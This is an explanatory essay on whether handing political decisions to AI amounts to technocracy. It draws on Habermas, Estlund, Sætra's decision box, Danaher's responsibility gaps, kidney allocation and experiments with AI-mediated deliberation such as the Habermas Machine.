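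The political scientist Sætra (2020), in *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence*, distinguishes technocracy from two other kinds of rule by the few. Epistocracy is rule by people who know about politics, history and economics, like Plato's philosopher-kings. Meritocracy is usually rule by people of high mental ability, whatever they know. An epistocrat would claim to know how to divide the river justly, while a technocrat is more likely to treat the whole problem as engineering. A machine could fill either role. Bostrom thinks people should adopt a superintelligence's moral opinions where they can, so the machine he describes is closer to Plato's philosophers than to the hydrologists.

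### From Saint-Simon to energy certificates

In 1819 the French nobleman Henri de Saint-Simon asked his readers to imagine that France had suddenly lost its three thousand best scientists, artists and craftsmen. He thought the country would need at least a generation to recover. If it instead lost thirty thousand princes, ministers, senior officials, clergy and rich landowners, he thought the French would be sad, because they were kind, but the state would come to no harm. He concluded that the wrong people were in charge. *Will vs. Reason* (Caramani 2017) traces this line of thought from Saint-Simon to the sociologists Auguste Comte and Karl Mannheim, and connects the technocratic movements of the 1920s and 1930s with the scientific management of factories.

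The word "technocracy" came later. Jańczuk (2026), in *Threats and Opportunities of Technocracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, notes that scholars often credit it to the American engineer William Henry Smyth. In *The Engineers and the Price System* (1921), the economist Thorstein Veblen proposed that technicians and workers take over from the absentee owners of big businesses. In the 1930s Howard Scott built a movement, Technocracy Inc., on these ideas and offered it as a cure for the Great Depression. Its members wanted to replace money with energy certificates, which citizens would spend on goods priced by the energy used to make them.

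Under that scheme, a price would be a measurement instead of the result of bargaining. It illustrates the technocratic hope and its limits, since somebody would still have to decide how many certificates each person received. The movement also had a rigid hierarchy, special insignia and a salute, which Jańczuk thinks reminded people too much of fascism for the movement to succeed.

Technocrats since then have mostly worked inside democracies. In 1977 the political scientist Robert Putnam described their outlook in terms that, as Jańczuk summarises them, have changed little:

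- Technique should replace politics.
- Politicians and political institutions deserve little trust.
- Rule by expertise fits poorly with democracy.
- Most social conflict comes from misinformation, and reasoning can resolve it.
- Debates about policy should be practical, without ideology or moralising.
- Progress and productivity matter more than how a society shares out what it has.

Leibniz's proposal to settle disputes by calculation depends on a version of the fourth belief. Someone who wants a machine to decide only because she is angry with politicians may hold the second belief and none of the others.

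### Habermas on technical and practical questions

In his essay "Technology and Science as 'Ideology'" (1968), the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas explained how technocratic thinking spreads. He distinguished technical questions from practical ones. A technical question, such as how to pump water over a mountain, asks how to reach a goal that people already have, and they can test the answer by seeing whether it works. A practical question, in his sense, asks how people want to live together, for example whether a region should go on living from farming. They can settle it only by talking until they find rules they accept.

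His argument about modern government runs roughly as follows:

1. In the nineteenth century, defenders of capitalism said that the market rewarded people fairly, so governments did not have to justify who got what.
2. Economic crises then forced governments to intervene, and they could no longer point to the market.
3. They justified themselves instead by delivering growth, stability and welfare.
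4. These look like technical tasks, so public debate about them seems pointless, and voters have little to do except choose between rival teams of managers.
5. Practical questions therefore drop out of politics, although nobody has answered them.

Habermas called this way of thinking an ideology because it protects those who benefit from present arrangements. He admitted it is harder to expose than older ideologies, since technical progress does deliver much of what governments promise.

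A machine would suit such a government because a program needs a goal before it can start. If the region asks for the "optimal" division of the river, the program will return one, and people may not notice that they have stopped asking the question about farming. Still, Habermas's account fits some parts of politics better than others. Voters have fought bitterly over abortion and immigration since 1968, so practical questions do not seem to have vanished. His argument is more convincing about institutions that governments set up to take a subject away from elected politicians, such as independent central banks.

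### The charge, step by step

Habermas was writing about governments and their experts. The charge against people who want a machine extends his reasoning to the experts' opponents:

1. They distrust experts and politicians, whom they regard as biased or self-serving.
2. They conclude that an unbiased machine should decide instead.
3. This makes sense only if there is a correct answer, standing above the parties, which human bias has kept from view.
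4. It also makes sense only if whoever knows that answer may impose it on everyone else.
5. Technocrats justify their own rule by exactly these two beliefs.

So, critics say, the machine's supporters have dismissed the technocrat and kept technocracy.

The first two steps describe many people accurately. The next two are much less secure, because someone might want an unbiased decision without thinking there is a correct one. A football captain who asks for a neutral referee to toss the coin does not think the toss will show which end his team deserves. But political scientists have found that anger at experts and faith in expertise have more in common than one would expect, which makes the charge more plausible.

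### What populists and technocrats share

Populists say that politics should follow the will of the people, and technocrats say that it should follow expert knowledge. They are usually enemies. Caramani nevertheless finds four beliefs that they share, and contrasts both with government by competing parties:

- Society has a single common interest, which people can discover.
- Politics means doing what is good for everyone, so it has no need of rival programmes or bargains between groups.
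- Parties and parliaments only distort the link between the people and those who lead them.
- Nobody should hold the leaders to account. For populists, the people would be punishing themselves, and for technocrats, the people are not competent to judge.

The disagreement is about how to find the common interest and what to think of anyone who disputes it.

| | Populism | Technocracy | Party government |
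|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the right policy | The will of the people | Expert reasoning | Competition and compromise |
| Voters' knowledge | Sufficient | Insufficient | Enough to choose between programmes |
| Reason to trust leaders | They are like us | They are not like us | They made promises we can check |
| Opponents | Corrupt | Irrational | Legitimate |

A person who wants a machine to divide the river because she thinks every party is corrupt combines a populist complaint with a technocratic remedy. On Caramani's account, this is easier than it looks, because populism and technocracy share four beliefs, and she can keep all of them when she moves from one to the other.

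Bickerton and Invernizzi Accetti, in *Populism and Technocracy*, reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. In party democracy, as they define it, parties turn particular interests into competing visions of the common good, and a policy is legitimate because it came out of fair elections and parliamentary debate, whether or not it matches some independent truth. They find that Ernesto Laclau, who defends populism, and Pierre Rosanvallon, whose work they read as a defence of technocracy, both attack party democracy.

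Rosanvallon's case is closer to the appeal to the machine, and someone could defend a governing machine in almost the same words. He points out that a majority is only part of the people, so an election cannot fully express what the whole people want. He concludes that independent authorities and expert commissions, which serve no party, can help to represent the public. Bickerton and Invernizzi Accetti call this a more "populist" defence of technocracy, because he sides with the people against their political leaders.

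In their later book, *Technopopulism* (2021), they argue that the two outlooks now mix in practice. According to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Book Review*, the book's examples include Tony Blair and Emmanuel Macron, who presented themselves as able to carry out the popular will competently.

None of this shows what a particular supporter of machine government thinks. Caramani describes ideal types, and Bickerton and Invernizzi Accetti examine the logic of two theorists. *People Haven't Had Enough of Experts*, a study of nine European democracies, measured citizens' attitudes to expertise, elitism and ordinary politics, and found separate groups with technocratic, populist and party-democratic profiles. A critic therefore cannot assume that everyone who despises politicians wants an expert, or a machine, to replace them.

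### What makes the expert boss

Bickerton and Invernizzi Accetti think that once people accept a standard of correctness that exists before politics, it is difficult to deny that those who know it best should rule. The American philosopher David Estlund does deny it. In "Why Not Epistocracy?" (2003) and *Democratic Authority* (2008), he divides the case for rule by the wise into three claims:

1. There are true standards by which to judge political decisions.
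2. Some people know those standards better than others.
3. Their knowledge gives them the right to rule.

Estlund is willing to accept the first two claims but rejects the third. His reply to the expert is, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor may know what her neighbour should eat, but that does not entitle her to control his diet. In Estlund's view, political authority needs a justification that every reasonable point of view could accept, and reasonable people disagree about who is wise.

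Much the same applies to a machine. If the farmers and the birdwatchers cannot agree on which hydrologist is wise, they are unlikely to agree on which program gives wise advice, or on whose tests should establish that. If a program found the fairest possible division of the river, the region would have an excellent reason to adopt that division, but the program would still have no right to open the sluice gates by itself.

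Estlund also objects, more practically, that even if educated people know more about politics, they may share an unidentified bias that could do more harm than their knowledge does good. Sætra treats this as part of the objection that technocrats are people too, and asks whether a computer might escape such bias. He grants that researchers often find human biases reproduced in algorithms. Replacing human rulers with a machine may also simply promote the people who look after it. Jańczuk illustrates this with Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Player Piano* (1952), in which a computer makes the political decisions, but managers and engineers live on one side of the river and nearly everyone else lives on the other.

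Estlund values democracy partly because it tends to make better decisions than chance would, so his argument does not excuse an assembly that discards the program's figures without reading them.

### Sætra's magical decision box

Sætra accepts the label of technocracy and defends it. He objects to writers who treat technocracy as harmful by definition, and he declines to assume at the outset that democracy is good in itself. His defence has three premises:

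1. The first purpose of politics is to find a society's fundamental moral values, and people should judge policies by those values.
2. Society should adopt the policies that are best by that test.
3. AI is better than people at finding and carrying out the best policies in certain areas, including engineering and complex social and economic problems.

He draws the preliminary conclusion that AI should have the power to make policy. He calls the defence shallow because it leaves out many problems, including bias, privacy and freedom. He does not believe the AI of 2020 could do the job, and says his paper is void if the third premise never comes true.

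To set aside questions about the technology, Sætra imagines a "magical decision box" of unknown origin. People enter goals, constraints and information, and the box returns policies. Rigorous tests have shown that these policies meet their goals far better than policies made by human experts, and nobody has found a major error. But nobody can discover how the box works or retrace its reasoning, even afterwards. Sætra asks whether a society that found such a box should use it.

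He offers two small pieces of evidence that AI might come to resemble the box. One is the AI Economist, a program that designed taxes for a simulated economy and made it more productive and more equal. The other is WeBuildAI, a project whose participants helped design an algorithm for distributing donated food. Deliveries became more efficient, and people thought the results were fairer. But a simulated economy is far simpler than a real one, and the food project worked partly because people shaped the algorithm themselves.

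The thought experiment leaves out how hard it is to test a policy. The region could check the box's forecast of the August flow within a year, but it would need decades to learn whether a policy had saved the wetland, and even then it could only estimate what another policy would have done. The argument also has the gap that Estlund identified, because its three premises concern which policies are best and who is best at finding them, but do not establish who may decide. Sætra fills this gap only later, when he adds the condition that people must set society's values.

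### Five objections and his answers

The objection that people need full participation in politics to be satisfied comes from Aristotle, who called humans political animals. Sætra answers that Aristotle also ranked the philosopher's life above the statesman's, and that a hedonist might happily swap politics for wealth and leisure. Most people take little part in politics now, so they would not lose much. He thinks they might even gain, because a debate about basic values is easier to join than one about tax schedules.

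A related objection is that people will not regard a government as legitimate if they have no part in it. Sætra replies that everyone would be equally free to debate society's values and equally excluded from making policy. He adds that Hobbes based legitimacy on a social contract, and that on some views participation matters only if it leads to better results. As he words it, the objection is about what people will accept. That is easier to answer than who has a right to decide, and it is a separate question, since people have accepted usurpers and rejected lawful governments.

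Some critics hold that computers should never make decisions that affect people's wellbeing. Sætra rightly objects that this is far too broad, because it would rule out systems that help a car brake. A narrower version of the criticism still applies to the box. Automatic brakes serve an aim the driver already has, but the farmers and the birdwatchers have no shared aim for the box to serve.

On transparency, Sætra argues that politicians already depend on experts whose reasoning they cannot follow, and that people can judge the machine by its results. The philosopher John Danaher had objected that a failing in present institutions is no reason to accept a worse one. Sætra replies that he claims only an improvement on what exists, not an ideal. But the assembly can ask a second hydrologist to check the first, while it has no second machine to consult and sees the results only after the farms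 have gone dry.

The last objection is that accountability becomes less clear when a machine decides. Sætra takes it more seriously than the objection about wellbeing, which he thinks is really a worry about accountability. His answer depends on how much of politics humans would still control.

### Whether people can set the ends and leave the means

Sætra's main condition is that people must decide democratically what they value and what a good society would look like. The machine would then choose the policies to achieve it. This differs from technocracy as Caramani describes it, in which technocrats set society's goals as well as the means. If goals and means can be separated as Sætra proposes, he has a good answer to much of the charge, because the policies would serve values chosen by the people rather than by the machine.

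Suppose the assembly instructs the box to give every household enough water for drinking and washing, and to keep the total economic loss as small as possible. The box calculates that farms in the upper valley earn very little per litre, so it cuts off their water and pays three hundred families to leave. This meets both instructions, but much of the region is horrified. The assembly had never listed the survival of the valley's villages as a goal because nobody had proposed ending them.

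Habermas discussed this problem in another essay in the same 1968 book, where he compared three models of politics. In the first, leaders choose the ends and experts supply the means. In the second, the technocratic model, experts leave leaders almost nothing to choose. He preferred the third, which he took from the American philosopher John Dewey, in which leaders and experts keep correcting each other. People learn from the experts what is possible, and they learn what they care about by seeing what they would have to give up for it.

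The assembly could write more detailed instructions, adding the villages, then the school in the next valley, then a limit on how far anyone may have to move. But the more it specifies, the more of the policy it makes itself. If it writes only "a fair and prosperous region", the box must decide what fairness requires, a question that Sætra reserves for people. He is aware of the difficulty. Following the Norwegian philosopher Arne Næss, he says that technical matters are political too, and that this is why he calls the arrangement a technocracy.

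He could reply that people may revise the goals whenever they dislike a result. But if the assembly sees only the results, it will learn about the villages after the families have left. If it reads each plan before it takes effect and can send it back, the box only gives advice, and the arrangement is hardly a technocracy.

The separation works best where nobody cares about the means. Sætra's example of traffic lights comes close, since few drivers mind which light changes first if they get home sooner and fewer people die. Even there, someone has to decide how much delay to accept to save a life. In the river dispute, people are arguing mostly about the means.

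### Who would answer for the box

Sætra admits that the usual arrangement, in which politicians answer for their officials, would break down, because politicians would not control the machine as they now control a bureaucracy. He suggests that the law could hold the machine's producers responsible, or that a human council could supervise it and make sure it does what people want. He also requires backup systems, checks for bias and a way for people to intervene when conditions change suddenly. He notes that many machine-learning models failed in the Covid-19 pandemic because they had learned from normal behaviour.

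Making producers liable would work for a faulty product. If the box misread a gauge and flooded a town, a court could make the company pay. It is harder to see what the company would have done wrong in the upper valley, where the box followed its instructions. Almost every policy leaves somebody worse off, and a company that had to compensate everyone harmed would never sell a box. Even with liability, voters could not remove the company's directors.

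A council is a better answer, because it could switch the box off and reverse its policies. But accountability also requires someone to explain the decision, and in this example nobody understands the box. A farmer who asked why her valley lost its water instead of the next one could learn what goals the council had set and how well the box had done in the past. The council could defend relying on the box, much as the hospital director could defend buying her ranking program, but it could not defend the choice of her valley.

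Sætra compares trust in the box with Leibniz's belief that God, being good, must have made the best possible world, so that apparent evils would make sense to anyone who knew what God knows. He says that if God had made the box, people should use it. The comparison is a little alarming for the farmer, because it treats every complaint as a failure to understand. But real AI systems are made by people and companies, many of them seeking profit, so Sætra thinks the systems need firm supervision.

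### Later criticism and Sætra's later view

Jańczuk, who draws on Sætra's paper, adopts the philosopher Stefan Rummens's sharper account of the conflict between technocracy and democracy. Technocrats base authority on expertise instead of election, put reason above the will of the people, and let a small group define the common good. Sætra's design avoids the last problem, because citizens would define the common good themselves. It does much less about the first, since the box would make policy because of its skill, without being elected. Jańczuk does not want to exclude experts from politics, and she sees real benefits in bringing their knowledge into democratic procedures.

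Sætra has since put more weight on democracy. Coeckelbergh and Sætra's *Climate change and the political pathways of AI* (2023) treats the choice between technocracy and democracy as a dilemma. Climate change makes the dilemma pressing because people who fear disaster may prefer a quick, effective answer to a slower democratic one.

Sætra's position is clearer in *Opportunities and potential pitfalls of AI-supported democracy*, a later essay for the political science blog The Loop. He warns that if democracy is valuable only as an effective way to make decisions, better machines will threaten it. He argues that deliberation also has a value that better decisions cannot replace, because citizens meet people whose preferences puzzle them, become curious and try to understand. He therefore wants AI to "facilitate deliberation, not replace it", though he still thinks it could help people identify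 effective environmental policies.

This is more a change of emphasis than a retraction, since the 2020 paper already required democratic control of society's values. But it weakens the earlier defence considerably. In 2020 he refused to assume that democracy had any value beyond its results, which was largely why the box looked attractive. If it matters that the farmer and the birdwatcher hear each other out, the region loses something when it is given a perfect division of the river before they have met.

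### The same charge against the critics

Critics of machine rule usually want people to control AI, often through ethics boards, auditors, technical standards and expert regulators. Other writers say this is also technocracy. Unver, in *From Technocracy to Democracy*, a 2026 article on the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, argues that such governance turns political questions about justice and acceptable risk into matters of technical compliance.

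Unver's strongest example is standards. European standards bodies, mainly CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, write the detailed rules for high-risk AI systems, and the law presumes that a company which follows an official standard has met the corresponding legal duty. A committee writing a standard for software that screens job applications may have to decide how much more often the software can wrongly reject women than men. Voters would recognise this question about fairness as political. According to Unver, industry and technical experts dominate such committees because taking part requires time, money and specialist knowledge.

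He finds similar faults in two other instruments. Voluntary codes of conduct let companies choose which extra duties to adopt and interpret them as they like, with little more than their reputation at stake. Regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test new systems under a regulator's supervision, mostly exclude the people on whom the systems will be used. In British and American trials of self-driving cars, for example, local road users had little say in the conditions.

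Unver would reform these rather than abolish them. He would reserve places on standards committees for representatives of the public interest and have the committees keep open records of their deliberations. He would back the codes with outside monitoring, independent audits and real penalties, and include citizens' panels in the sandboxes. Some of these remedies also need experts, because an ordinary citizen cannot audit a language model, so the charge of technocracy could be made against the auditors too.

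The charge need not succeed against them. An auditor who reports to parliament that a system fails its tests is giving advice, which parliament may ignore. A standards committee is closer to ruling, since its choices take effect without a vote. Its defenders can say that an elected parliament passed the law, set the general aims and left the committee only the details. But this is almost exactly Sætra's defence of his box, so a critic who accepts it for the committee should explain why they reject it for the machine.

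Outsiders can read a committee's standard, find the clause they object to and demand that the committee defend it, which nobody can do with an opaque machine. This supports the committee only in part, because the difference is very small when a committee meets in private and publishes no reasons.

### Who escapes the charge

The charge is fair against anyone who says that a machine should rule because it knows best. Replacing a human expert with a program does not answer Estlund's question. The charge is also fair against a state like the one Dubarle imagined, which calls the machine an adviser but always obeys it and punishes those who do not cooperate.

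The charge fails against someone who wants the machine to estimate the August flow and the assembly to decide how to divide the water. She believes that factual questions have correct answers, as nearly everyone does, but claims no right to impose them. The charge also fails against two farmers who agree to let a program settle their quarrel over a shared pump. Their consent binds them, as it would with Hobbes's arbitrator, even if they don't think the program has found the truth.

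A family might want a program to allocate council flats because officials favour their friends. The family wants the officials' own rule applied honestly and might be just as content with a lottery, so its appeal to the machine is not technocratic. Albania's prime minister made a similar claim about Diella when he said that it had no personal interests. That claim has other weaknesses, but it does not depend on the idea that a correct technical answer entitles the machine to govern.

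Sætra's technocracy partly escapes the charge because voters would choose the goals, which gives the arrangement some democratic authority. But all decisions about how to meet those goals would rest on the machine's superior skill, and in a dispute like the one over the river, most of the politics concerns those decisions.

Critics have to pass the same test. A critic who wants moral philosophers, not machines, to decide moral questions is proposing another epistocracy. A critic who says the decision belongs to the people it will bind has a better answer, but must accept that those people might vote to use the machine. If he would forbid them to do so even for a year, with the power to change their minds, on the grounds that he knows better than they do what self-government requires, Estlund's question applies to him too.

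## When handing over a decision is a responsible act

A society that let a machine make some decisions for a year, and kept the power to take them back, would be doing something fairly familiar. Societies already leave certain decisions to judges, central banks or lotteries to keep them away from the people with the most to gain, and hardly anyone calls this an escape from responsibility. If this can be responsible, critics of the machine need to explain why leaving a decision to a program is different.

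### Courts, central banks, lotteries and Ulysses

Courts exist partly so that people do not judge their own cases. A senior English judge can lose her post only if both Houses of Parliament ask for her removal, so a minister who loses a case cannot dismiss her for it. She is still accountable for her rulings because she gives reasons for them, a higher court can reverse them, and Parliament can change the law she applied.

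A government facing an election is tempted to cut interest rates, because the growth comes before the vote and the inflation after it. Giving the decision to a central bank deals with this temptation, and in 1997 the British government let the Bank of England set rates. Ministers still choose the inflation target, and if inflation misses it by more than one percentage point, the Bank's governor has to explain why in a public letter. Members of Parliament question the committee that sets rates, and Parliament could repeal the law that gives it this power. The arrangement has critics, since interest rates help some people and hurt others, but it is clear who is responsible for setting them.

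Lotteries are the closest to a machine, because a draw has no stake in the result. In *Solomonic Judgements* (1989), the social theorist Jon Elster defended them for cases in which people cannot work out the better option by reasoning, or in which doing so would take too long or do too much harm. In child custody, one of his main examples, a court may spend months trying to decide which parent would be better for the child, hurt the child and still end up guessing, so Elster took tossing a coin seriously as an alternative. He thought people resist lotteries because they want reasons for their decisions even when they have none.

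A lottery still needs people who can answer for it. In December 1969, American officials drew capsules containing birthdays from a jar to set the order for drafting young men for the Vietnam War. They had loaded the capsules month by month and mixed them badly, so men born late in the year tended to get low numbers and be called up early. Because everyone knew what a fair draw would look like, statisticians could show that this one was unfair.

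People also bind themselves in advance. Homer's Ulysses has his sailors tie him to the mast so that he can listen to the Sirens without steering towards them, and tells them to ignore him if he begs for release. British gamblers can do something similar through GAMSTOP, which bars them from licensed gambling websites for six months, a year or five years and does not let them cancel early. Someone who does this is using her judgement to predict that she will judge badly later. Binding other people is harder to justify, and Jon Elster came to doubt that constitutions are self-binding, because their makers mostly bind others.

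| Device | Who chooses it | Who can revoke it | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court | The constitution's makers or the legislature | A higher court for one ruling, the legislature for the law | The judge, through her reasons |
| Independent central bank | Parliament | Parliament | The governor for meeting the target, ministers for choosing it |
| Lottery | Whoever adopts it | The same people, before the next draw | Those who set the entry rules and ran the draw |
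| Binding oneself | The person bound | Nobody until the term ends | The person bound |

The table has no row for machines because the answers depend on how people set them up. A machine can have no stake in the outcome, as with a lottery, and still distinguish between cases, as a court does. But anyone can see why a well-run draw gives everybody the same chance, whereas people have to test whether a program is fair.

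### Danaher's case for leaving a gap

All these devices leave somebody answerable. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, argues that this is sometimes more than people should want. His case for accepting some responsibility gaps has three premises:

1. Moral choices are often tragic, meaning that they involve a conflict between obligations that no decision can fully resolve.
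2. People cope with such choices by deceiving themselves, by delegating or by taking responsibility, and each of these has costs.
3. Machines make delegation cheaper.

Danaher supports the first premise with a comparison from the philosopher Bernard Williams. A man who believes he married on a Friday drops that belief completely when he learns the date was a Saturday. But someone who wants both a holiday in Aruba and a fellowship in New York may still want the fellowship after choosing the holiday. Williams thought moral conflicts were like the second case. A doctor who can save only one of two patients may choose well and still feel that she failed the other. Danaher argues that this happens so often because values such as freedom and equality do not reduce to one scale, and because people are not interchangeable, so saving one person does not cancel a duty to another.

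Some philosophers deny that such dilemmas exist. They argue that nobody can have a duty to do the impossible, so the doctor never had a duty to save both patients. Others would settle the choice by comparing the years of life each patient stands to gain. Danaher replies that these answers do not match how the choice feels, and that his argument requires only that there seems to be a dilemma or that we are unsure whether there is one. But the feeling is weak evidence that the doctor did anything wrong. If she did nothing wrong, people should stop blaming her, whether or not they have a machine to make the choice.

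The second premise is easier to accept. Self-deception protects people from guilt and lets them carry on, but it hides the truth. Taking responsibility builds character, but it also invites people to blame the decision-maker for a loss that no choice could have avoided. Delegating moves the burden to someone else, who may suffer for it. Danaher's example is the moderators who review traumatic posts for Facebook so that others don't have to see them.

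As far as anyone knows, a machine does not suffer. People could therefore hand it a tragic choice without harming the recipient, but only if they do not then trace the responsibility back to a human being. Danaher limits the argument to tragic choices and to systems that people have good reason to trust. He also warns that people who delegate too often may lose the ability to make moral choices.

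One objection to Danaher is that a lottery would do the same job. He agrees that it sometimes would, but argues that when money is divided between hospitals, for instance, people want someone or something to weigh the considerations. The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci objects that hospital managers would be responsible for an allocation they made themselves, so they cannot become less responsible by having a machine make it. Danaher replies that the decision to delegate may be entirely blameless, and that in a true dilemma nobody deserved blame for the outcome in the first place. He compares delegating to two farmers asking an arbitrator to divide a field because they cannot agree on what is fair. They use an arbitrator to separate their choice from the arbitrator's.

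He also considers the worry that companies will use machines to disguise their own choices, as critics accused Facebook of doing when it blamed a complex algorithm for letting advertisers target antisemites. He wants open debate before anyone delegates, and public insurance funds to compensate people for unexpected harm.

Danaher's answer to the last objection, that programming a machine forces people to state their trade-offs and so could make a tragic choice more painful, is the least convincing. He partly agrees, but suggests that people might then prefer a system that does not show how it weighs one thing against another. Yet he also says that people should delegate only when they are confident that the system takes account of those trade-offs, and it is hard to see how they could be confident if the system does not show them.

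### Who gets the kidney

Allocating scarce organs is a good test case, because someone on the waiting list will die whatever the rule. In *Tragic Choices* (1978), the legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Philip Bobbitt separated two decisions that are easy to confuse: how much of a scarce good a society provides, and who gets it.

Their book discusses kidney dialysis. In the early 1960s a hospital programme in Seattle had far more patients than machines, and a committee made up mostly of laypeople chose whom to treat, considering such things as occupation, income and number of dependants. Many Americans were appalled when a magazine described how the committee worked. In 1972 Congress agreed to pay for dialysis for nearly everyone who needed it. The shortage had been largely the result of a decision about money, although it had seemed unavoidable.

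Calabresi and Bobbitt thought that societies keep switching between markets, lotteries, political bodies and custom because people eventually see which value each method sacrifices. They also described "aresponsible" bodies, such as juries, which give a verdict without reasons and then disband, so nobody can press them to explain it. An opaque machine that allocated organs would also be aresponsible, but unlike a jury, it would remain in place after each decision.

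Suppose a health minister refuses to pay for more donor coordinators and buys such a machine to allocate the kidneys that are available. When a patient dies, the minister can say that the choice was tragic and that nobody made it. He escapes blame, but the patient gains nothing and her family no longer has him to question. The burdens that Danaher wants to reduce fall mainly on people who make decisions, and the most powerful of these people often determine how severe the shortage is.

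Danaher has a partial reply. People in a hurry to blame someone often pick a subordinate who had little control, and a responsibility gap would protect her too. That is a good reason to spare the surgeon who follows the list in the middle of the night, but not the minister who refused to pay when he could have chosen otherwise.

The US kidney allocation system shows that surgeons can be relieved of a decision without leaving a gap in responsibility. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes how patients, doctors and advocates remade the system after complaints that it was unfair to older people and some demographic groups and neglected urgent cases. The new algorithm weighs ten variables. David Robinson's history of the process, *Voices in the Code* (2022), recounts the long dispute over an early proposal to rank patients largely by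 the extra years of life a transplant would give them. The final rules use a test of that sort only for the best fifth of kidneys. By Tessler and colleagues' count, the process took 20 years.

A surgeon under this system does not have to choose between two patients herself, and few people would blame her for following the list. But the public bodies that run it still have to defend the ten variables, and patients can campaign to change them. This gives Danaher much of the relief he wants, because it separates blame from the duty to explain, and only blame has to be removed to provide that relief.

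### Four conditions, tried on three roles

The devices and the kidney case suggest four conditions under which handing over a decision does not displace responsibility:

- A named person answers for the arrangement and its results.
- People affected can contest the reasons before someone with the power to change something.
- People with the right to choose the aim have chosen it openly.
- Those whom the arrangement binds can withdraw it.

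A lottery can satisfy the condition about reasons even though no reason lies behind its result, because the loser can contest the decision to use a lottery, the list of entrants and the conduct of the draw. People who use an opaque program that is supposed to weigh each patient's case owe the patient more than that, because the program treats patients differently on some ground.

The condition about withdrawal is compatible with binding oneself if the power to withdraw applies to future cases and takes time to use. Without those limits, the commitment would be as useless as a rope that Ulysses could untie. Parliament can take back control of interest rates from the Bank of England by passing a law, but a chancellor cannot telephone the Bank the week before an election and order a cut. Kant objected to arrangements that no later generation may reopen, so his objection does not apply to a fixed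 term or a slow procedure for repeal.

Suppose a program advises a surgeon by ranking the patients for a kidney, and she decides. She is the named person, can explain why she followed or rejected the ranking, and can stop using the program. If the hospital has also been open about the aim, this arrangement meets all four conditions. It meets them only formally if she approves every ranking without the time or information to question it, as often happens when institutions rely on human oversight. Advisory programs can also make other people more accountable. *AI and democracy* (Page, 2026) describes Rosie, a program that Brazilian activists launched in 2016 to flag suspicious expense claims by members of parliament. Rosie publishes its findings, and the politicians have to explain themselves.

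Handing a dispute to a program as arbiter is harder to do responsibly. Suppose two transplant centres both claim a kidney and have agreed in advance to accept a program's ruling. Their agreement can state the aim, name an official who answers for the program and let either centre leave at the end of the year. But a kidney lasts only a day or so outside the body, so an appeal would come too late for the patient who lost. Patients need a chance to check and correct their records while they wait for a kidney. An appeal about a refund on an online marketplace is much simpler, because the company can return the money later.

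A machine ruler would set the policy itself, including how many coordinators to hire and whether to presume that the dead consented to donate. An official could answer for relying on the machine, but perhaps not for any particular rule it made. The machine's aim would have to be as broad as saving lives fairly, which would leave it to decide what fairness means. Voters could legally withdraw its powers after ten years, but by then the ministry might no longer employ anyone who knew how to do the job. Sætra's proposed supervisory council and backup systems would help more with withdrawing the machine's powers than with explaining its decisions.

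A central bank is a kind of ruler, and handing decisions to it is fairly responsible because it controls one main instrument, pursues a published target and has a governor who must explain its decisions. Handing a machine an equally narrow task might be responsible too, but most proposals for machine government are much broader.

### A machine that drafts a common statement

A machine can also help people settle a dispute themselves, which may leave them much less to hand over. The best-known attempt is the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind named after Jürgen Habermas because he held that people who reason together under ideal conditions would come to agree. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of it on more than 5,000 people in Britain.

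In a typical round, five people considered a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, without talking to one another:

1. Each person privately wrote a short opinion.
2. One language model drafted many possible group statements. A second model predicted how each person would rank them, and the system held a simulated election with those predicted votes.
3. The participants ranked the leading drafts, and the winner went back to them for written criticism.
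4. The machine used the criticisms to write revised statements, which the participants ranked again.
5. They chose between the first winner and the revised one.

To compare the machine with people, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and made one member of each group the mediator, who was offered a bonus for writing statements that the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56% of the time. They also endorsed the machine's statements more strongly, even after the researchers adjusted for their greater length. However, the mediators were not professionals, and their groups had no round of criticism.

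Opinions also moved closer together. The researchers measured agreement by subtracting the smaller side's share of the group from the larger side's, so a group split four to one scored 60 points. In three sets of groups, agreement rose by about eight points on average. In one of them, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Groups that only read one another's opinions did not converge. Some evidence suggested that people converged just as much when a human mediator wrote the better statement, so the benefit may come more from mediation than from the machine.

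Minority views had a weight of 0.29 in the first drafts, which matched the minority's share of the group. This weight measures how close the statements were in meaning to each side's opinions. It rose to 0.36 after the criticisms, but people's own opinions still shifted towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

The team then ran an online citizens' assembly with 200 people who reflected the British population. Over three weekly sessions, support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit did not change. This assembly reproduced the main results, but no independent team appears to have done so. Participants also did not hear the expert testimony that citizens' assemblies normally include.

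### What the critics say about consensus

Some critics object to making consensus the aim. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's argument that Habermas never thought deliberation should be organised to produce consensus, so a machine that optimises for it may work against the kind of discussion he valued. Palomo Hernández adds that the target, the training data and the voting method all contain a view of what deliberation is for. By the conditions above, the participants should have had a say in that view, but in the experiments the researchers chose it.

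Others object to the predicted votes. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will*, point out that the system infers what people would want instead of asking them. Participants vote afterwards, but only on drafts that have already won the simulated election. Tessler and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that the predictions may be worse for people who write in non-standard English, and suggest letting participants see and correct them.

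That paper also looks at larger groups. A machine summarising the opinions of a thousand residents might produce something bland, and people would struggle to tell whether it had invented some of the opinions. The proposed remedy is to divide the residents into a hundred groups of ten, find a common statement in each group, and then combine the statements ten at a time, so that people could inspect the text at every level. Tessler and colleagues concede that people who never meet may miss out on the trust and empathy that come from talking face to face, which may matter when they have to carry out what they agreed.

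### From speaking for people to questioning them

Habermolt, a public website, gives each user an AI agent that interviews her and then takes part in debates while she is away. Users can correct anything their agent has said, but Low, Duys and colleagues (2026), in *Habermolt*, found that only 8 of the 91 users whose agents had submitted an opinion ever revised one. The agents also tended to sound alike. In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions that agents wrote on their own began with the same phrase. Opinions varied more when the agent had first interviewed its user about the topic.

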